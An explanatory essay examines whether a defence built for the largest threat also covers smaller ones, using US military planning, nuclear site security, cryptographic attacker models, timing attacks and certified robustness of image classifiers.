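# Does guarding against the largest threat cover the smaller ones?

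## The argument and its premises

People who plan defences usually know of more threats than they can prepare for separately. They often prepare for the most serious one and assume that the same defence will cover the rest. A town on a river does this when it builds a flood wall to the height of the worst flood it expects. A wall that holds back five metres of water also holds back three, so the town needs no separate plan for a three-metre flood. Military planners reason the same way about wars, and engineers about accidents.

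A *threat* here is a way harm could come about, by attack or by accident. A *defence* is any measure meant to prevent a threat, stop it or limit its harm. A defence *covers* a threat if it keeps the harm from that threat within the accepted limit, so the wall covers the three-metre flood even if some water seeps into cellars, provided the town has accepted wet cellars. The *coverage argument* is the claim that a defence built for the largest threat also covers the smaller ones. A smaller threat that this defence does not cover is a *gap*, and the town may well have one. A cloudburst over the streets behind the wall drops far less water than the river carries in flood, but the wall does not keep that water out and may even stop it from draining away.

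### Knowing about a threat and stopping it

"We have planned for the worst" can mean that studying the largest threat teaches enough about the rest, or that stopping the largest threat stops the rest. People often treat these as the same claim, though either can be true without the other.

Suppose the town's engineers have studied only the record flood. The wall still protects the town from three-metre floods, even if the engineers have no idea how often those floods come or how fast they rise. Now suppose their study of the record flood was thorough and included a survey of the ground, drains and rainfall of the whole valley. An engineer can use that survey to work out which streets a cloudburst will flood, but the wall will not stop that flooding.

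In the second case, the town knows it lacks pumps. In the first, its ignorance does no harm while the wall stands, but the engineers still need a general reason to believe that the smaller floods are no danger, such as the fact that water that cannot reach the top of a wall does not go over it. Without such a reason, they would have to examine each smaller threat to find out whether they could have skipped it, so the argument would save no work.

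### Why planners want it

Planning only for the largest threat can save a great deal of work. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Paul Davis, an analyst at the research institute RAND, lists fifteen wars and interventions overseas to which the US Department of Defense might have to send forces, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an attack on drug lords in Latin America. Defence of the homeland, space and the seas would need three more lists. Each of the fifteen also divides into many cases, depending on how much warning there is, which allies help and whether the enemy uses weapons of mass destruction.

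Davis criticizes planning for one specific threat, but he also narrows the list of operations to plan for. He keeps seven especially hard ones and sets the rest aside because, he argues, most of the other capabilities "will come along naturally". This is still a coverage argument, with seven operations in place of one large threat. But he does not assume that preparing for large operations covers every small one. His seven include intervention to stop the killing in a small conflict, which a planner who relied on size alone would have dropped.

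Money is the other constraint. In *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, Colonel John Troxell of the US Army reviewed the history of American force planning for the Army War College (Troxell, 1997). He quotes the Defense Department's annual report for 1984, which described tailoring a separate force to each region where the country might have to fight as too costly. He adds that planning against one recognisable enemy has a political advantage, because it lets the military answer a question that Congress and the public can follow, whether the country would win.

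The current American version of the argument concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* (2025), Caitlin Lee, who directs a research programme at RAND, reports the reasoning that the invasion is the worst case and so the best test, and that a military that can win there is probably ready for anything less demanding. She calls this sensible before setting out her objections.

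### The premises

The coverage argument needs three premises:

1. The threat that the planner has chosen is the largest.
2. A defence that stops the largest threat stops each smaller one.
3. A defence that covers each threat singly also covers them in combination.

In Premise 1, "largest" can mean most harmful or hardest to stop. The argument requires the second meaning. A meteor strike would do more harm than a burglary, but it doesn't follow that a meteor shelter keeps out burglars.

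There are two ways to support premise 2. One is *containment*, which means that the larger attacker can do everything the smaller attacker can. If a lock defeats a burglar who has a crowbar and a drill, whichever he uses, it also defeats a burglar who has only the crowbar. This follows logically, so it needs no separate test with the second burglar. But the lock has to defeat the better-equipped burglar whatever he tries, and a test in which he used only the drill would not show that the lock resists a crowbar.

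The other premise is that the defence works at least as well against smaller threats as against large ones. This is true of flood walls but not of many other defences. A fire sprinkler, for example, opens when the air around it reaches a set temperature, so it can put out a blaze but stay shut while a smouldering sofa fills the room with smoke.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because planners tend to examine threats one at a time. A fire brigade with four engines may be able to handle any single fire in its district and still fail when three break out on the same night. This problem matters little for walls and locks, since holding back one flood does not use up a wall. But engines, crews and ammunition committed to one threat are unavailable for the next.

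The argument does not need a fourth premise that attackers will not *switch* from a guarded method or target to a less guarded one. If the defence covers every threat, singly and together, an attacker who switches only meets another part of the defence. Switching does harm only where there is a gap, and it makes the gap more dangerous, because a planner who dismissed it as unlikely to be exploited was judging from a time when attackers had easier options. Critics of massive retaliation, the American policy of the 1950s that relied on the threat of nuclear attack, emphasized this problem.

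### Lesser included cases in American force planning

Military planners call a smaller threat a *lesser included case* when they assume that it requires nothing beyond what the largest threat requires. In *Organizing, Training, and Equipping the Air Force for Crises and Lesser Conflicts*, RAND analysts Builder and Karasik (1995) trace the assumption to the planning process that took shape under Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. From then on, planners assumed that any force adequate for a major war would also be adequate for other crises and smaller conflicts.

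McNamara wanted forces for "two and a half" wars: a Soviet attack in Europe, a Chinese attack in Asia and a lesser contingency somewhere else. According to Troxell, he reasoned that forces able to cope with the most threatening contingencies should suffice for the unexpected ones. He sized the forces against the Soviet Union and China but also had them trained and equipped for flexibility, and a general reserve with eight Army divisions stood ready for limited wars. The lesser contingency, or "half-war," turned out to be Vietnam, which according to Air & Space Forces Magazine was at least the equal of what planners later called a major regional conflict.

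The assumption caused little trouble for most of the Cold War, which seems to have been due more to spare capacity than to any relation between large wars and small ones. In Troxell's account, the force was big enough to meet every other need, from humanitarian work to small interventions, as a "lesser-included" requirement. Builder and Karasik agree that the supporting units were generally adequate when the forces were larger and the small operations fewer, but add that some people doubted the assumption even then.

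After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American planners kept the same method for a new largest threat. The Clinton administration's 1993 defence review sized the armed forces to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time, using Iraq and North Korea as examples. In 1996, Secretary of Defense William Perry explained that regional wars had once counted as lesser cases of a global war, but that the danger they posed was now, in words that Troxell quotes, "neither lesser nor included". Peacekeeping, disaster relief and the policing of no-fly zones became the new lesser cases. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Two-War Strategy Begins To Fade Away* (2005), the services expected a force that could handle two regional wars to be strong enough for all of these.

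To see how that expectation was holding up, RAND researchers visited the staffs of the American regional commands in the first three months of 1994. They asked, among other things, what kind of crisis each command dreaded most and what it wanted more of. The armed forces were very busy by then. Builder and Karasik (*An Air Force for Crises and Lesser Conflicts*, 1995) count more than 20 non-routine operations abroad since Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, and none of the 20 or more was a major war.

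According to Builder and Karasik, the strain fell on airlift, airborne warning aircraft (AWACS, the flying radar stations that direct other aircraft), reconnaissance, and the specialised aircraft that suppress air defences on the ground. AWACS crews sometimes spent more than 200 days a year away from home. The Air Force's chief of staff wanted a limit of 120 days, and in 1994 the crews of 13 of its 20 major aircraft types exceeded it. Ordinary fighters and bombers, which made up most of the force, were under no particular stress, because small operations never needed as many of them as a war would.

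Builder and Karasik state openly that they write as advocates for taking small operations more seriously, so a second opinion is useful. In *Peace Operations*, GAO, which audits for Congress, found the same pattern, with heavy stress on specialised aircraft and on the Army's supply and transport units, and less on armoured divisions and on general-purpose combat aircraft outside Europe.

*Bettering the Balance* (Hosmer, Leed and colleagues, 1997), also from RAND, explains how a small operation comes to occupy so much of a large force, in this case the Army. The usual count includes only the soldiers in the theatre, but other units are preparing to go, travelling or recovering. In the Somalia operation of the early 1990s, these units could hold up to four times as many soldiers as the theatre itself. Shorter tours tie up more units. The researchers calculated that an operation employing ten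 units ties up another fifteen if tours last 180 days, and another twenty if they last 120. Most units also have fewer soldiers in peacetime than they need in order to deploy, so those that deployed took soldiers from units that stayed at home. The Army drew on 62 units to fill ten military police companies for Somalia, 1,193 soldiers in all.

All this casts doubt on premise 3 before the others. The trouble came when operations in Rwanda, Bosnia, Haiti and northern Iraq needed the same few crews at once or one after another, some of them for years. Nobody found that an air force built for two wars was unable to fly relief supplies to Rwanda. The small operations also weakened the defence against the largest threat. The Air Force had been saving the remaining flying life of its old transport aircraft for a major war, and Builder and Karasik report that relief flights were using it up before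 the replacements arrived.

Premise 2 also has problems, though narrower ones. In Somalia the Army hauled relief supplies over dirt roads with truck tractors built for paved ones, and Hosmer and colleagues report that at times only one in five was fit for use. The task was smaller than a war but harder on the trucks. Builder and Karasik list equipment that a force designed for major war would not otherwise have, such as a means of quelling a riot from the air without killing anyone. They also note that much of the airlift, like many of the support units, belonged to the reserves, which the military might not be able to call on without a national emergency. A famine might not qualify as one, so the force available for a smaller threat could be smaller than the one available for a major war.

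Some evidence even counts against premise 1. In *Air Force Operations Overseas in Peacetime* (1998), Thaler and Norton thought that commitments short of war might soon require a larger Air Force than major regional aggression would.

Troxell defends the two-war force against this kind of criticism. His best point is that a state can decline to send troops to a civil war, or pull them out if a major war begins, and that failing in a second regional war would be worse than missing a fifth or sixth peace operation. This is a good argument for putting major wars first, but it doesn't show that preparing for them covers smaller operations, since it accepts that some will be missed. Troops pulled out of a small operation also may not be ready in time. The 1993 review assumed about 45 days between the starts of the two wars, while Hosmer and colleagues estimated that a unit needs anywhere from a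 few weeks to several months to recover its combat skills after a small operation.

Troxell also answers that the Army can fill its shortages with reservists, allies and contractors, or by changing its mix of units, which it reviews every two years against the full range of missions. He is probably right that the shortages are manageable. Hosmer and colleagues thought that the Army had enough of most types of unit for a limited number of small operations alongside a regional war, and that about seven thousand more soldiers would have eliminated the shortage of support troops in Somalia. They also advised against a special peacekeeping unit, because soldiers who cannot fight command no respect as peacekeepers. The force built for a large war therefore covered much of what the small missions needed, but the Army found the remaining gaps by checking those missions separately, which treating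 them as lesser included cases is supposed to make unnecessary.

The Pentagon decided to overhaul the two-war standard in 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that officials had concluded it made no allowance for long missions such as the war in Iraq. The reasoning behind the standard is still in use. Lee worries that forces built around a short, decisive fight for Taiwan may be poorly suited to a long war, a war in the Indian Ocean, or one in which China strikes American ports. The think tank CNAS (2020) still applies the old term to nuclear forces, treating the deterrence of North Korea and Iran as a lesser included case if those forces suffice to deter Russia and China. But it recommends a separate missile defence against North Korea and Iran, whose arsenals are small enough that shooting their missiles down is a realistic aim. The Russian and Chinese arsenals are too large and sophisticated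 for that, so the United States has to rely on the threat of retaliation.

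## What makes one threat larger than another

Premise 1 takes for granted that threats have an order of size. They have several, and the orders disagree.

For example, an imaginary museum faces an armed raid, a night burglary and theft by an employee. Its defences need the capacity to withstand force and the capacity to control people who already have keys, passwords or the guards' trust. The table rates how much of each capacity a threat requires, with higher numbers meaning more, and also lists losses and frequencies. All the numbers are made up.

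| Threat | Force | Inside access | Loss | Happens once in | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed raid | 9 | 2 | 20 million | 200 years | 100,000 |
| Night burglary | 5 | 1 | 5 million | 25 years | 200,000 |
| Theft by an employee | 0 | 9 | 2 million | 5 years | 400,000 |

The museum's director ranks the threats by the harm they do, as AI developers do when they set thresholds of severe harm, and puts the raid first. A police adviser ranks them by the attackers' skill and resources and also puts the raid first, since it takes weapons, vehicles and a practised crew, while the employee needs only a key. The insurer ranks them by expected loss, which is probability times harm, and puts the employee first and the raid last. The engineer who designs the locks and alarms compares the defences each threat requires and finds no single largest threat, because the raid requires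 the most resistance to force and the employee the most control over insiders.

This disagreement arises in nuclear security. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) explains that American officials set a *design basis threat*, the attack a nuclear site must be able to defend against. The Department of Energy sets a tougher one for sites that store nuclear weapons than for sites where the danger is sabotage that releases radioactive material. Its officials expected the theft or detonation of a weapon to have consequences "orders of magnitude" greater than those of sabotage. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates power plants, added that theft takes more capable attackers because they must defeat a site's security on the way in and again on the way out, while saboteurs willing to die only need to get in.

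Theft is therefore the larger threat, both by harm and by the attackers' resources. But guards who miss the thieves on the way in can still save the weapon by stopping them as they leave. Saboteurs would have done their damage by then, so a defence that relied on sealing the exits could stop theft but not sabotage, the smaller threat.

A planner can tell what a defence will cover only by ranking threats by the demand they place on it. Whether a door holds does not depend on the value of the paintings behind it or the number of years between attempts. The attackers' skill is a useful clue to that demand, but the one thief whom the museum's guards and steel doors do not stop is the least equipped.

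The other rankings are also useful. Harm determines whether a threat exceeds the accepted limit. If the museum decided that it could bear any loss up to 2 million, it would not need to guard against the employee's theft. Expected loss matters when money is short. Suppose each point of capacity costs the same and the museum can afford eleven. Buying nine points against force and two against insiders would stop the raid and the burglary, saving 300,000 a year on average. Buying two against force and nine against insiders would stop only the employee, but save 400,000. The second purchase prevents more expected loss, but expected losses don't show whether locks bought for the raid will also stop the employee.

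### Dominance

One threat *dominates* another if it demands at least as much of the defence in every respect. To state this exactly, write a threat t as a list of demands (t₁, …, tₙ) and a defence d as a list of capacities (d₁, …, dₙ) in the same respects. The defence d covers t if dᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i. A threat s dominates t if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i. A defence that covers a threat then covers everything that the threat dominates:

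1. If d covers s and s dominates t, then dᵢ ≥ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i.
2. So dᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i, which means that d covers t.

The raid, (9, 2), dominates the burglary, (5, 1), so a defence with capacities (9, 2) covers both. It does not cover the employee, (0, 9), because its capacity against insiders is 2 and the employee requires 9.

Guarding against threat s is certain to cover threat t only if s dominates t. Otherwise, t requires more in at least one respect, and a defence that provides only what s requires fails there. A defence that provides more may still cover t, as the spare capacity of American forces seems to have done for small operations during the Cold War.

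Dominance is a partial order, which means it ranks some pairs of threats but not others. Neither the raid nor the employee dominates the other, so the museum has no largest threat in the sense that premise 1 requires. Covering all three threats takes (9, 9), the highest figure in each column, which no single threat on the list requires.

Adding the figures gives a ranking, with the raid at 11, the employee at 9 and the burglary at 6. But a sum lets a threat's strength in one respect offset its weakness in another, even though a defence against one kind of strength may not work against another. Thicker doors, for example, do not stop a thief with a key. Any single score has this fault, so the threat with the highest score may not be at least as strong as the others in every respect.

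How often one threat dominates another depends on how many demands there are and whether they rise together. If the demands were unrelated, one of any two threats would dominate the other half the time with two demands, but only one time in 64 with seven. Among attackers, dominance seems to be more common than that. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, rates eight levels of attacker on seven attributes, including secrecy, time to prepare, technical staff, knowledge of computers and access to restricted systems. In 22 of the 28 pairs, one level is at least as high as the other on all seven.

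That figure makes the coverage argument look stronger than it is, though, because Duggan and colleagues stipulated that level 1 would be highest on everything and assumed that attackers with more technical staff also have more knowledge and better access. Even so, level 2 doesn't rank above level 3 on everything. Level 2 has longer to prepare and knows more about physical systems, but level 3 knows more about computers. A site that prepared only for level 2 could be short of protection against level 3's hackers.

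The museum's employee fits none of the levels in their table. He is a lone attacker with high access, but both levels for one or a few people have low access. Duggan and colleagues advise putting such an attacker into the most similar level. That would probably mean recording the employee's access as low, even though his access is the only thing about him that requires serious protection.

Dominance also depends on which demands the planner lists. Suppose the museum adds a third, the ability to notice an intruder. Armed raiders announce themselves, so the raid demands 1, while a burglar tries to go unnoticed, so the burglary demands 6. The raid, now (9, 2, 1), no longer dominates the burglary, now (5, 1, 6), although neither crime has changed. Dominance is easier to prove with a short list, but the result may be wrong because the list omits a demand that matters.

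Comparing threats on a long list of attributes is safer, but each added attribute makes it less likely that one threat dominates the rest. In its guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency asks governments to consider some twenty attributes of each potential adversary, from explosives and transport to funding and whether any insiders would be passive, active or violent. With that many attributes, a planner is unlikely to find one threat that dominates all the others.

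American nuclear regulators list several threats instead of relying on finding the largest one. The rule in force in July 2026, *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires protection against an armed assault, an internal threat, a land vehicle bomb, a waterborne vehicle bomb and a cyber attack. It lists the internal threat separately even though the assault already includes help from insiders. This makes sense because guarding against an employee who works alone and patiently may require checks that guarding against an assault does not.

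### Threats that no defence can stop

The threat that dominates the others may be one that nobody can stop, in which case there is no defence against it that could also cover the smaller threats. *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a humorous essay on computer security, divides adversaries into the Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) and everyone else. Mickens argues that a good password and some caution about email will probably be enough against everyone else, but that nothing will stop the Mossad.

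SecurityWeek's *Can You Mitigate Against Mission Impossible?* argues that effort spent on unstoppable attackers is wasted while easier ways in stay open. For example, researchers keep showing that a realistic mask can fool a phone's face recognition. But anyone able to make the mask could also watch the owner type the passcode, or have someone snatch the phone while it is unlocked.

The museum could waste its money in the same way. Suppose it fears a commando team that requires 30 points against both force and insiders, and it spends 18 points on resisting force and none on insiders. The resulting defense, (18, 0), stops neither the commandos nor any of the three ordinary threats, since even the burglary requires 1 point against insiders. The same money spent as (9, 9) would cover all three ordinary threats.

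The National Research Council's *High-grade Threats* (1991), an appendix to its book *Computers at Risk*, explains why the strongest attackers are so hard to defend against. They organise a break-in like an industrial project, raising money in advance and employing full-time staff from several disciplines. They obtain a copy of the target system and experiment on it without alerting the owners. Designers who expect only common hackers can ignore large classes of weaknesses, because those hackers look for the easiest way in. A high-grade attacker looks for the most obscure weakness, because it will stay useful longest. For instance, he may alter the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor that runs an encryption scheme, and leave the scheme itself alone.

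Designers who expect such an attacker have to check the system down to its lowest layer, which can rule out parts made abroad or by commercial rivals. They also need backup components, extreme secrecy during development, and a system simple enough to secure. Even then, the National Research Council thought no one could guarantee that the system would hold, and it did not expect anyone would ever be able to protect many components to this standard.

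Planners can answer the objection by preparing for the largest threat they can stop. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 Defense Science Board report for the Pentagon, comes close to this. It sorts attackers into six tiers. The lowest two mainly exploit known weaknesses, the middle two can discover new ones, and the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in well-protected systems. The Board judged that good defences could stop the lowest two tiers, that the middle two also required measures such as limiting damage, and that the top two required deterrence because no defence would fully keep them out. Protecting every system to the highest standard was unaffordable, so the Board proposed doing this for a small part of the force, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds.

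A measure that works against the largest threat, such as deterrence, may not work against smaller ones. The Defense Science Board expected deterrence to keep working only because the top tiers consisted of a few states with much to lose, and because the United States was confident it could identify whoever launched a devastating attack. A criminal gang may have little to lose and be harder to identify. The Board also reported that Pentagon test teams were defeating the military's own systems with tools anyone could download, which gives some support to SecurityWeek's complaint.

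The coverage argument still holds if the defender chooses the largest threat it can stop, but the conclusion is weaker. The defence covers whatever the chosen threat dominates, and larger threats need a separate response. There may also be no single largest stoppable threat. The museum with a budget of eleven points, for example, can stop the raid or the employee, but not both.

Another danger is that planners will define the threat by what they are willing to pay for. GAO found signs of this in the NRC's revision of its design basis threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The nuclear industry objected to several weapons on the draft list. It wrote that one would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete and that another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. The NRC's staff dropped some of the weapons the industry had objected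 to. The commissioners then removed two more that the staff had thought terrorists could plausibly use, saying that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop them. They never defined what was reasonable. NRC officials told GAO that the staff made its changes because of further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences it was reasonable to require. GAO did not dispute that the commissioners could consider such limits, but wanted the criteria written down.

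The practice is defensible if the regulator says openly what it has left out and who will deal with it. World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations* that a later version of the rule covered attacks by land, water and internet but not by air. Even excellent test results under this rule therefore don't show whether a plant could withstand an attack by aircraft.

Planning for an unstoppable attacker can still be useful, because a defence can block some of the methods he would use. The National Research Council told designers to begin by making the system safe from hackers and criminals, since a high-grade attacker could otherwise learn about it through simple break-ins. The Defense Science Board reported that top-tier attackers usually try simple methods first. Closing these routes makes it harder for the strongest attackers to get started and protects against many weaker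 ones. But a planner doesn't need to study the strongest attackers to find these routes, and the Council advised working upwards from the smaller threat.

The Council suggested that organisations concentrate on recovery if they consider a high-grade attack possible but unlikely. Recovery can keep the harm within the accepted limit even when the attacker gets in. A bank that restores its records from a backup within an hour may have covered an attack that it could not prevent, and the backup also helps after a fire. But a backup does not bring back stolen secrets, and the Council itself said that high-grade attackers had mostly been after secrets.

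### The largest threat anyone has imagined

The largest threat on a planner's list may not be the largest there is. The Fukushima nuclear plant withstood the 2011 earthquake, but the tsunami that followed was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for and went over the seawall.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. It calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". The NRC's staff relied largely on past experience when they revised the design basis threat. According to GAO, they based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells and the size of the vehicle bomb on earlier bombings, and they left out infiltration by air because terrorists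 had made little use of it against fixed sites. The IAEA advises governments to consider credible capabilities even if no attacker has demonstrated them, and warns that a system designed only for known threats might fail against future ones.

A defence against the planner's largest threat will also stop any threat that the largest one dominates, including threats nobody has imagined. This is perhaps the best reason to want the coverage argument to work. Duggan and colleagues hoped for this when they proposed planning against levels of capability, so that one set of measures would work against both known and unknown attackers.

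A safety margin can help against an unimagined threat that demands more of something already on the list, as a higher wave does, but not against one whose demand is missing from the list. The museum could double its capacities from (9, 9) to (18, 18) and still lose its watercolours to a burst pipe.

Carpenter and colleagues propose finding such threats in advance by having one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and then having insurers estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Such estimates rank threats by harm and expected loss, so they do not show what a defence would cover. The scenarios may be more useful for that, because a step-by-step account of how the harm happens can reveal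 a demand that the planner left off the list.

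## Smaller attacks that are part of a larger one

If a larger attacker can do everything a smaller one can, it can also make the demands that nobody thought to list, so containment does not depend on a complete list. Containment is hard to establish for burglars and armies, because nobody can write down everything a burglar might do. Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers define their attackers mathematically, so they can prove premise 2 for some pairs of threats and disprove it for others.

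### Encryption

In public-key encryption, each user has two keys. Anyone can use the public key to turn a message into a *ciphertext*, which is unreadable, but only the owner has the secret key that turns it back.

Cryptographers define secrecy with a game. The attacker writes two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, known as the *challenge*. The attacker says which message it contains. His *advantage* is twice his probability of being right, minus one, so it is 0 if he guesses at random and 1 if he is always right. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

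*Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compares attackers with different powers in this game. In a *chosen-plaintext attack*, the attacker can encrypt any message he likes. Nobody can prevent this, since he has the public key. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, he can also have ciphertexts decrypted, as if he had a sealed box that applied the secret key without revealing it. In the strongest version, he can use the box both before and after he receives the challenge, on any ciphertext except the challenge itself.

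A real server can act as a crude version of the box. Boldyreva's lecture slides, *Public-key encryption*, describe Bleichenbacher's attack on an early version of SSL, a protocol for securing internet connections. The attacker intercepted an encrypted session key and sent altered versions of it to the server, one after another. The server replied each time that the ciphertext was valid or invalid, and from these replies the attacker eventually worked out the key.

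Some schemes are safe only from an attacker who doesn't have the box. A suitable version of the ElGamal scheme is one example, provided that a mathematical problem called decisional Diffie-Hellman is as hard as cryptographers think. One part of an ElGamal ciphertext is the message multiplied by a number that the attacker doesn't know. If he multiplies that part by 4 and puts the altered ciphertext into the box, he gets back four times the message, which he can divide by 4. (ElGamal works with remainders after division by a large prime, but dividing by 4 is possible there too.) The rules allow this because the altered ciphertext is not the challenge.

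Security against chosen-plaintext attacks therefore does not imply security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The reverse implication does hold, and the proof is short:

1. Take a scheme that is secure against every chosen-ciphertext attacker, and let A be any chosen-plaintext attacker.
2. Let B be an attacker who has the decryption box but never uses it, and who otherwise does exactly what A does.
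3. B wins whenever A wins, so they have the same advantage, and they need the same computing time.
4. B is a chosen-ciphertext attacker, so his advantage is negligible. A's advantage is therefore negligible too.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scheme works, so it applies to every public-key scheme, including those not yet invented. But it needs the word "every" in step 1, just as the lock had to defeat both of the burglar's tools.

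*Formal Models for Cryptography* says more loosely that systems secure against powerful attackers are certainly secure against more limited ones. This is true only if the weaker attacker is more limited in every respect. In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Phan and Pointcheval (2004) count an attacker's uses of the box before and after the challenge separately. They show that no number of uses afterwards can replace a single use before, or the other way round. As with dominance, then, some pairs of attackers have no order. For example, neither an attacker with one use before the challenge nor an attacker with a thousand uses after it contains the other.

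### What must stay the same

A and B differ only in their access to the box. They have the same goal and computing resources, and they reach the system through the same channels. The proof fails if any of these changes.

An attacker may want to alter a message instead of reading it. A scheme is *non-malleable* if nobody who sees a ciphertext can produce a different one whose message has a known relation to the original. Bellare and colleagues prove that a scheme can keep messages secret from an attacker who has the box but must give it back before he receives the challenge, and still let an attacker who never has the box alter messages.

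Any scheme that is secure against that attacker can be turned into a new one that encrypts each message twice, once as it is and once with every 1 changed to 0 and every 0 to 1. The recipient decrypts the first half and ignores the second. The messages are still secret, because the original scheme hides both halves. But an attacker can swap the halves without using the box, and the recipient will then read the flipped message. If the message is a vote, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the attacker has changed the vote without learning what it was.

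Protection against tampering doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Bellare and colleagues show that a scheme can resist tampering by attackers without the box and still fail to keep messages secret from attackers who have it. (Both results assume that there are schemes secure enough to start from.)

If the attacker can keep using the box after he has seen the challenge, however, a scheme that keeps messages secret from him also stops him from tampering with them. If he could turn the challenge into a related ciphertext, he could put that into the box and use the answer to work out the message in the challenge. With the voting scheme, he would swap the halves, have the box decrypt the result and reverse the answer. Bellare and colleagues needed a separate proof to show that a defence against one goal covers the other here.

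The definition of success can also differ between two attackers who seem to want the same thing. In *secure computation*, several people calculate a joint result from their private information without showing it to one another. A *semi-honest* attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn what he can from the messages he receives, while a *malicious* attacker may do anything. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) points out that, under the usual definitions, a protocol that is secure against a malicious attacker may not be secure against a semi-honest one, even though the malicious attacker can do everything the semi-honest one can.

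The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* defines security against both semi-honest and malicious attackers. Each definition compares the protocol with an ideal arrangement in which everyone gives their information to a trusted referee, who returns only the result. The protocol is secure if the attacker learns nothing more than he could have learned from the referee. But only a malicious attacker is allowed to lie to the referee.

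For example, suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether they would both like to meet, and only Ben will receive the answer. If Ben would not like to meet, he should learn nothing about what Ann wants. A protocol in which Ann tells Ben what she wants counts as secure against a malicious Ben, because he could have found out anyway by telling the referee "yes". It does not count as secure against a semi-honest Ben who wants to say no, because the referee would have told him only that they do not both want to meet. Hazay and Lindell call this a technicality and fix it by letting the semi-honest attacker change his answer too. Both attackers are then held to the same standard, and security against the malicious one implies security against the semi-honest one.

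Computing resources matter because the security of these schemes rests on problems that are hard but not impossible to solve. According to Boldyreva, the Cramer-Shoup scheme, a relative of ElGamal, is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks if decisional Diffie-Hellman is hard and the scheme uses a suitable hash function. An attacker with enough computing power to calculate the secret key from the public one could read everything without using the box. The design would not protect against him, even though he would have less access than the attacker the designers planned for.

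The last condition concerns the channels through which an attacker gets information. The attacker in the game sees only ciphertexts and the answers from the box, but an attacker with access to a real device may also be able to measure the time it takes, the power it uses and the radiation it gives off. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that the time alone can reveal a whole secret key.

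The systems he studied raise a number to a secret power. A simple program does this by going through the key one bit at a time, with an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. Some multiplications take longer than others, depending on the numbers. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can therefore work out which ciphertexts would make the next extra multiplication slow. If the device tends to take longer on those ciphertexts, the next bit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0. The attacker then uses the same timings to find the bit after that. If he gets a bit wrong, the pattern disappears for the bits that follow, so he knows to go back.

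Kocher tried this timing attack on a widely available encryption toolkit running on a 120-MHz Pentium. With 250 timings, the right guess about a piece of the key fitted the data better than a wrong one in 88 per cent of trials. The attacker may only have to eavesdrop and time the replies, so he can get the key with less access than a chosen-ciphertext attacker has. This does not refute the proof, which is about attackers who cannot time the replies.

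Random delays are a weak remedy, because the attacker can average them out by collecting more timings. Kocher preferred to have the device multiply each input by a secret random number and correct the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers the device is working on. This does not provably stop every timing attack, and attacks based on power use or radiation may need further defenses. The patent *Differential power analysis method and apparatus* notes that small devices often have no room or budget for physical shielding.

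Designers could also assume that their strongest attacker can measure timing. A scheme secure against that attacker would then be secure against any attacker with the same timing measurements and fewer other abilities. But the designers would need a new proof of security, and that proof would not cover an attacker who measured power consumption.

### Bounded changes to an image

Machine learning has a geometric version of the same problem. An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "cat" or "lorry". Attackers can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers therefore try to prove that no change up to a certain size will alter the label, which requires a way to measure the size of a change.

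A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. Let each value run from 0 to 1, and write a change to the image as a list (δ₁, …, δ₃₀₇₂). There are two common measures of its size:

- The *maximum change* is the largest |δᵢ|, that is, the most that any single value moves.
- The *Euclidean size* is √(δ₁² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the old image and the new one.

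If an attacker changes two values by 0.3 and 0.4, the maximum change is 0.4 and the Euclidean size is 0.5.

If a classifier keeps its label for every change up to size r, it also keeps it for every change up to a smaller size s measured the same way, because the changes up to r include all the changes up to s.

This no longer works when the measure changes. Suppose someone has proved that a classifier gives the same label as long as no input value changes by more than 8/255, or about 0.031. The table shows what this guarantee covers.

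| Change to the image | Maximum change | Euclidean size | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes |
| Every value by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.50 | Yes |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| One value by 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |

The largest change that the guarantee covers has a Euclidean size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, but the guarantee covers every change only up to a Euclidean size of 0.031. A change of size 0.04 can fall outside it, since an attacker can put the whole 0.04 into one value. The second and third changes have the same Euclidean size, and the guarantee covers only the one that is spread over the whole image. The classifier might also withstand the other, but the proof does not show this.

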